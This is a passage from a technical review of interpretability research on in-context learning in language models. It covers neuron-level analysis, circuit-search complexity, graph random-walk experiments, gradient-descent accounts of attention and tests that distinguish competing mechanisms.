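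Two technical studies from November 2026 used more explicit tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons write as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" in response to both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, which look unrelated if one considers only what activates the neuron. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This test would not detect a neuron that contributed one concept in one prompt and an unrelated concept in another. Shone and Dunlap also confirm that changing a fact usually takes many neurons, although most of them represent something related to the fact.

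*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons were good enough to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages where a neuron fired from random text. However, some neurons had several unrelated uses.

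However, a small average increase in loss could hide a large effect on in-context learning. If the loss is 2 nats per token, a 2.9% increase is 0.058 nats per token. If the same total increase fell on only one token in a hundred, it would be 5.8 nats on each of those tokens, more than the margin of the review prompt.

Larger models also use more neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons per layer for each token. At that size, 102,400 pairs of neurons could interact between two layers, and a clear description of each neuron doesn't show what a pair does together. Nanda makes a similar objection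 about combinations of neurons.

These results don't cover attention heads, which do most of the lookup in Qwen3-4B. The vector a head copies has no equivalent of neurons. If we rotate that vector and reverse the rotation in the next matrix, the head's output stays the same even though every entry in the vector changes. The individual entries have no meaning of their own, so researchers have to find meaningful directions some other way.

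### The cost of searching

If the responsible components act in groups, an experimenter needs to test groups, but there are too many to test them all. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,152 heads in total. These form about 663,000 pairs, $6\times10^{42}$ groups of twenty, and $2^{1152}$, or about $10^{347}$, groups of any size. At a thousand tests per second, testing every pair would take eleven minutes, and testing every group of twenty would take about $10^{32}$ years.

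A better search algorithm can't remove the difficulty in general. Suppose each head can produce the right answer by itself on some prompts, and a circuit is sufficient if it includes at least one head that works for each prompt. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is then the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Real heads can also depend on or oppose one another, which makes the search even harder. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in 2024 that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable even for plain multilayer perceptrons, and that several remain intractable when an approximate answer is enough.

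These are worst-case results, mostly about finding the best possible circuit. A researcher who only wants a small circuit can start with every head and discard any whose removal leaves the behaviour intact, until removing any remaining head would change the behaviour. For Qwen3-4B that takes at most 664,128 tests. The resulting circuit may be much larger than necessary, and if two heads can each compensate for the other's removal, which one remains depends on which the researcher tested first.

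Attribution graphs trace a single prediction backwards, which avoids testing groups of components. Each node is an active feature or neuron, and each arrow shows how much one node adds to another. The standard method, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, fixes the attention weights at their values from that prompt. Because each head then mixes values in fixed proportions, the contributions can be added up. The graph can show that "bar" reached the answer from the labels after complaints, but it can't show why the heads attended to those labels.

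In a task with arbitrary labels, the demonstrations determine the answer by determining where the reader heads attend, so a graph that holds attention fixed leaves out most of what we want to know. When Gao and Gao fixed the attention queries in layers 24 to 35, the effect of their two query heads fell from 0.53 nats to 0.04. A graph with fixed attention would presumably miss about the same share of that effect, more than 90%.

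Two developments from 2026 address parts of this problem. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do, and uses them directly for circuit tracing, which removes the need to train a second network. It is an improvement for MLPs. For attention, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, trained separate networks on GPT-2 to rewrite each head's queries and keys as sums of features. The score that one position gives another then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

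$$s=\frac{1}{8}\Bigl(b_Q+\sum_i a_i u_i\Bigr)\cdot\Bigl(b_K+\sum_j a'_j u'_j\Bigr)$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the strengths of the active query and key features, $u_i$ and $u'_j$ are their directions, and $b_Q$ and $b_K$ are constants. A single term might represent a match between "the query is a complaint" and "this label followed a complaint". But with up to 20 active features on each side, each position can have up to 400 such terms. One of Gao and Gao's twelve-demonstration prompts has 149 tokens, so one head could have almost 60,000 terms at the final arrow. The softmax then compares all the positions, so a large term matters only if no other position has a similar one.

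### Different heads in different models

A list of heads from one model is usually no use in another. The main readers are in layers 21 to 29 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and layers 14 to 27 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. The list can also change with the task. Gao and Gao had to add 110 heads to the Qwen circuit when the labels were real words.

Within the Qwen3 family, though, the positions match closely. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights have the same number of layers, and their five strongest readers are in the same positions, as are their five strongest brakes. Two random selections of five heads from the 640 tested would match about once in 900 billion tries. The two smaller models share the positions of their top two brakes and of nine readers. Gao and Gao can't tell whether the matches come from the networks' initialisation, the order of the training data or something about the task.

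They argue that models from different families use the same algorithm even where the heads differ. They count a step as replicated if the same intervention has an effect in the same direction, the interval excludes zero and the control shows no effect, so the size of the effect can vary widely. The architecture also makes some of the shared steps unavoidable. Softmax attention weights must sum to one, and a class stored at a label can affect a head's attention pattern only through that label's key. Finding these steps in every model is weak evidence that training arrived at the same solution. The brakes are better evidence, because they appear in both Qwen and Llama and nothing in the architecture requires them.

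Directions transfer more readily between versions of a model than between different models. The gate direction that Gao and Gao found in the base version of Qwen3-4B also detected repeated labels in the instruction-tuned version, on all 144 prompts, without refitting. For each of the other model sizes and families, they had to find the direction again from new pairs of prompts. Minder and colleagues also found a separate direction for each model family when they looked for what controls whether a model uses the prompt or stored facts.

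Gao and Gao tested no model above 8 billion weights. Bakalova and colleagues tested models of up to 27 billion, but only on familiar tasks. Cammarata reports similar neuron results in models with trillions of weights, including Kimi K3, but those audits describe what individual neurons do, not how a model of that size looks up a label or weighs it against the word's meaning.

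## When two mechanisms explain the same behaviour

Researchers can find the components behind an answer without knowing how the model reached it. Two mechanisms can produce the same answers on every prompt that researchers test but different answers on others. Activations can also contain information that a decoder can read but that has no effect on the answer. Both problems arise in a task that several groups studied in 2025 and 2026, in which a model reads a random walk on a hidden graph.

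Here is a small graph, laid out as a grid of words:

```
apple   bird    car
egg     house   milk
plane   opera   box
```

A walk on a grid of words moves at each step to the word directly above, below, left or right, producing a sequence such as "apple bird house milk car". The prompt contains only this sequence, and the model has to predict a word that could come next. After "car", both "bird" and "milk" are correct because both are next to it on the grid.

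An induction head can do this by copying the word that followed an earlier "car", since that word is always a neighbour. A model could instead infer the grid's layout and use that to predict the next word. Suppose "egg" and "house" are neighbours, but a long walk covers the whole grid without ever stepping between them, and ends at "egg". The model could predict only "apple" or "plane" by copying, but it could also predict "house" from the layout.

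| Test | A model that copies steps | A model that uses a map |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a long walk | valid neighbour | valid neighbour |
| Continue from "egg" in the walk above | apple or plane | apple, plane or house |
| Name the word two places below another | fails | succeeds |
| Delete the map from the activations | no change | worse predictions |

Most of the experiments use the first test, which can't distinguish between the two mechanisms. The usual score is the total probability the model assigns to all valid neighbours, so a model that always copied the same neighbour would get a perfect score.

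### A map in Llama's activations

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave Llama-3.1-8B walks on a grid of 16 unrelated words. They averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most, called the first two principal components. With a long enough walk, the plot at layer 26 of 32 looked like the grid. To measure the match, they summed the squared distances between neighbouring words:

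$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. This energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues infer that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

They also considered copying as an explanation. If a model needed to see a word only once to copy a neighbour, its accuracy on a grid of 25 words should reach about $1-(24/25)^{50}$, or 87%, after 50 tokens. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly and then faster, and assuming that the model needed to see a word twice didn't fit the results either. This rules out a model that copies perfectly after one or two sightings, but not one that copies more reliably as a step recurs.

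Another test used the days of the week, placed on a ring in scrambled order. The first two principal components still showed the calendar order from pretraining, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions still followed the scrambled ring, so the most prominent structure in the activations was not the one that determined the answer.

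### The map as a by-product

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that copying explains both the accuracy and the map. Arditi ranked Llama's 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they behaved like induction heads or previous-token heads, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Map |
|---|---|---|
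| None | about 90% | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 85% | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 40% | still clear |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 30% | disrupted |

The second-last row shows that a clear map isn't enough for good predictions. The last row suggests where the map comes from. Previous-token heads mix in the preceding word, which in a walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many visits, each word's vector becomes a mixture of itself and its neighbours:

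$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j$$

$N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. When Arditi applied this step once to random vectors, which have no structure, the grid appeared in the plot. After mixing, two adjacent words in the middle of a 4 × 4 grid have a cosine of about 0.4, and two diagonal ones about 0.1. Words in opposite corners of the grid stay near zero.

The toy model leaves out the matrices that a real head applies to what it copies. It also doesn't explain why the map takes so long to form, as Arditi acknowledges. Park and colleagues averaged over only 50 tokens, so a fixed amount of mixing should give much the same map after 100 tokens as after 1,000.

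Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, replicated the map and then deleted it by removing the three directions that best captured it over ten walks. This lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions had no effect. Deleting the map also lowered accuracy when the top 32 copying heads had already been removed, from 28% to 20%, close to the chance level of 18.8%. Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how these heads help.

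The random control is too weak, though. Ransome chose the three directions because the words' activations differ most along them, so deleting them also removes some of the information that distinguishes the words, which a copying circuit needs too. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost none of that information. A fairer control would delete directions along which the words differ just as much but which don't show the map.

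### Asking the model to use the map

A model with a usable map should be able to answer other questions with it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using three sizes of Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 13B. They call a representation inert in a given context if it has no causal effect on the response, even if a decoder can read it.

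In the first experiment, the models continued walks reliably when the answer came straight after the last word, but did poorly when a few formatting tokens came in between. The map was about equally good in both cases. Copying would explain the difference, because after the formatting tokens, the last token is no longer a word from the walk, so an induction head has no earlier occurrence in the walk to copy from.

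In the second experiment, the prompt followed the walk with worked examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two places below it. On the 4 × 4 grid, accuracy was about 40%. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead of a walk, some models exceeded 75%, so they could learn the rule but had trouble applying it to a layout they had to infer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading models of 2025, did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

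These failures are good evidence that the map is of little use for a new task. They are weaker evidence that it is of little use for the original task, since a model could use the map to continue a walk without being able to apply it to a rule about positions.

### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate copying from inference by mixing two graphs. Their prompts for Llama-3.1-8B alternated between 100-token segments of walks on a 16-word grid and a 16-word ring, in varying proportions. They argue that a model inferring structure should need more evidence for the grid, because the grid takes 96 bits to describe (24 links at 4 bits each) and the ring takes 64, while a model that copies should treat both graphs alike.

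The model needed more evidence for the grid than for the ring, and still more as the share of ring text grew. But a model that only copied earlier steps could behave the same way. The grid has 48 possible steps, counting both directions, and the ring has 32, so each grid step recurs less often in a walk of a given length. More ring text also leaves fewer grid steps to copy.

In the equal mixture, Kowalyshyn and colleagues found both graphs in the activations, in directions at right angles to each other. They consider this hard to reconcile with copying, which should blend the two. But principal components are always at right angles, so the angle is not evidence of separate maps. In the ring experiment, their numerical measure of the match also got worse as the walk got longer, rising from 0.785 to 0.828 (lower is better).

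Their interventions are more informative. They paired a grid walk with a ring walk that ended on the same word, and scored each run by the average logit of that word's grid neighbours minus the average logit of its ring neighbours. Then they copied the whole residual stream at the last position from the grid run into the ring run.

| Layer | Share of the difference transferred |
|---|---|
| 16 | 60% |
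| 26 | 86% |
| 30 | 99% |

The layer 30 figure is nearly inevitable, because the model has almost no layers left in which to change the answer. With the patch at that layer, the model also favoured grid neighbours that the ring prompt had never placed next to the current word. But the patched activation came from a grid walk of 1,400 tokens, which had probably shown those steps many times, so the model could have copied them from earlier in that walk.

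The steering vector was the average activation on grid walks minus the average on ring walks. Adding it to the activations on new ring prompts at the highest strength moved the score 45% of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it 2%, and a vector made after shuffling the graph labels moved it less than 1%. So the activations contain a general signal about which graph applies, and it affects the output. But the score is a difference, so it would also rise if the vector only weakened the copying of ring steps. Individual grid steps that the ring prompt had not shown were much harder to steer.

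Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inferring structure run in parallel. That fits the steering result, but none of their prompts tests the decisive case, which is a step that the layout implies but that appears in neither walk.

### A structure that the model does use

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model gives the word that fits a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Llama-3.1 70B answered 75% of the items correctly after one demonstration and 88% after 24. From the middle layers on, the activations for different concepts kept the same arrangement relative to one another within a shared subspace, and the arrangement became more stable with more demonstrations.

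Xu and colleagues ran four tests of whether the model uses this subspace. They restored only that part of the activation in a corrupted prompt, deleted it, kept it while deleting everything else, and transferred it between prompts. They conclude that the subspace is central to the model's predictions.

The deletion test has the same weakness as Ransome's. The subspace holds most of the variation between queries, so removing it would damage almost any mechanism, and a random subspace is again a weak control. The transfer test is harder to pass. It takes the difference between two concepts' activations under one set of demonstrations, rotates it to fit another set, and checks whether adding it there changes the answer from one word to the other. The rotation is computed from other concepts, so the test succeeds only if the concepts' activations are arranged similarly under both sets.

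This is consistent with the findings of Lepori and colleagues. Llama learned in pretraining what a moon is and how it relates to a star, and the demonstrations mainly establish that it should name the concept. But it can learn that "egg" is above "plane" only from the prompt. A model may have trouble using relations it has just read even if it readily uses those it learned in pretraining.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

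Another pair of explanations concerns what attention computes from the demonstrations. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) propose that a transformer trains a small model on the demonstrations as it processes them, without changing its own weights.

Suppose each demonstration pairs an input $x_i$ with a number $y_i$, and the small model predicts $y=Wx$. Gradient descent changes $W$ a little at a time in the direction that reduces the squared error. Starting from $W=0$, one step with learning rate $\eta$ on $N$ demonstrations gives

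$$\Delta W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i x_i^{\top}$$

so the prediction for a new input $x_q$ is

$$\Delta W x_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

An attention head without the softmax computes exactly this sum if its keys are the inputs $x_i$, its values are the answers $y_i$ and its query is $x_q$. With the demonstrations 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the query 3 and a learning rate of 0.4, for example, the sum is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is the right answer for a rule that doubles its input.

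Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single attention layer of this kind on random linear problems. It matched one step of gradient descent almost perfectly, even on inputs scaled differently from those in training. Weights halfway between the trained and hand-made ones worked equally well, so training had found essentially the same solution. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent by also transforming the inputs between steps.

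The main objections are about how this set-up differs from a pretrained language model. The construction drops the softmax and puts each input and its answer in the same token, and the trained models saw only regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues found that transformers can learn to merge inputs and answers that arrive in separate tokens, which removes one of these differences. They still expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and say the mechanism they describe may be one of many.

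Gao and Gao report that the circuit they traced for arbitrary labels is a lookup with no step resembling a gradient update. That finding covers only labelling, so it doesn't show how the same models would handle a regression problem.

The sum above is also a lookup, in which each stored answer counts in proportion to how well its key matches the query. The lookup and gradient descent accounts first differ at the second step, where gradient descent works from the errors left by the first. In the doubling example, the first step leaves no error, so a second step of gradient descent changes nothing, whereas a second lookup would add another 6. An experimenter testing for gradient descent in a language model should therefore look for this correction of errors, because a weighted sum over demonstrations fits both accounts.

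### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

It might seem that a complete search inside a network would settle such questions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that it need not, even for networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One of their networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. At least two simple algorithms do this:

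- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two algorithms give the same output for all four inputs but compute different intermediate values. The first has the same intermediate values when only A is 1 as when only B is 1, while the second has different ones. We would therefore expect to be able to tell from the activations which algorithm the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. These had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each of their neurons as logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose values responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's own values would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

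As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because it left less spare capacity.

The counts somewhat overstate the problem, because the same algorithm in two sets of neurons counts as two incompatible explanations. The networks are also tiny and have no attention, and Méloux and colleagues leave open whether language models have the same problem. But the result shows that passing a standard causal test doesn't make an explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, since several explanations can work equally well for that.

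### Tests that can tell mechanisms apart

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tests the common claim that a given attention head carries a given computation. The usual evidence is that removing the head harms performance on the task, that a decoder can read the task from the head's activation, and that restoring the activation undoes the harm. Quirke also tests whether the activation can carry the computation into a different prompt.

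In one case, Qwen2.5-7B added and subtracted clock times. Removing five attention heads lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 1.88 nats, and restoring the leading head's activation across the prompt recovered 82% of that loss. Quirke then copied that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21 nats. Copying the activation from another subtraction prompt instead raised it by 1.34 nats. The patch had therefore moved general information about the prompt rather than the operation, although the first result alone looked like a transfer of addition.

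Quirke tested attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and none passed all four tests. The models could still have a portable signal for the operation, either in MLPs or spread over many heads. The method could also miss such a signal. A function vector known to carry a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task.

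Building a mechanism by hand tests whether the proposed parts are enough to produce the behaviour. Gao and Gao set the weights of a three-layer transformer without MLPs to follow their account of label lookup. The first layer stores each sentence's class at its label and marks repeated labels, the second pools those marks into the gate, and the third looks up the answer. The table shows how this model responded to interventions like those they had used on the pretrained models.

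| Prompt | Intervention | Attention on the sink | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label repeats | none | 67% | 0.24 |
| No label repeats | add the gate signal | near zero | 0.73 |
| Labels repeat | none | 2% | 0.83 |
| Labels repeat | remove the repeat detector | 54% | 0.39 |

The parts therefore work together as described, although a hand-built model can't show that training would produce them.
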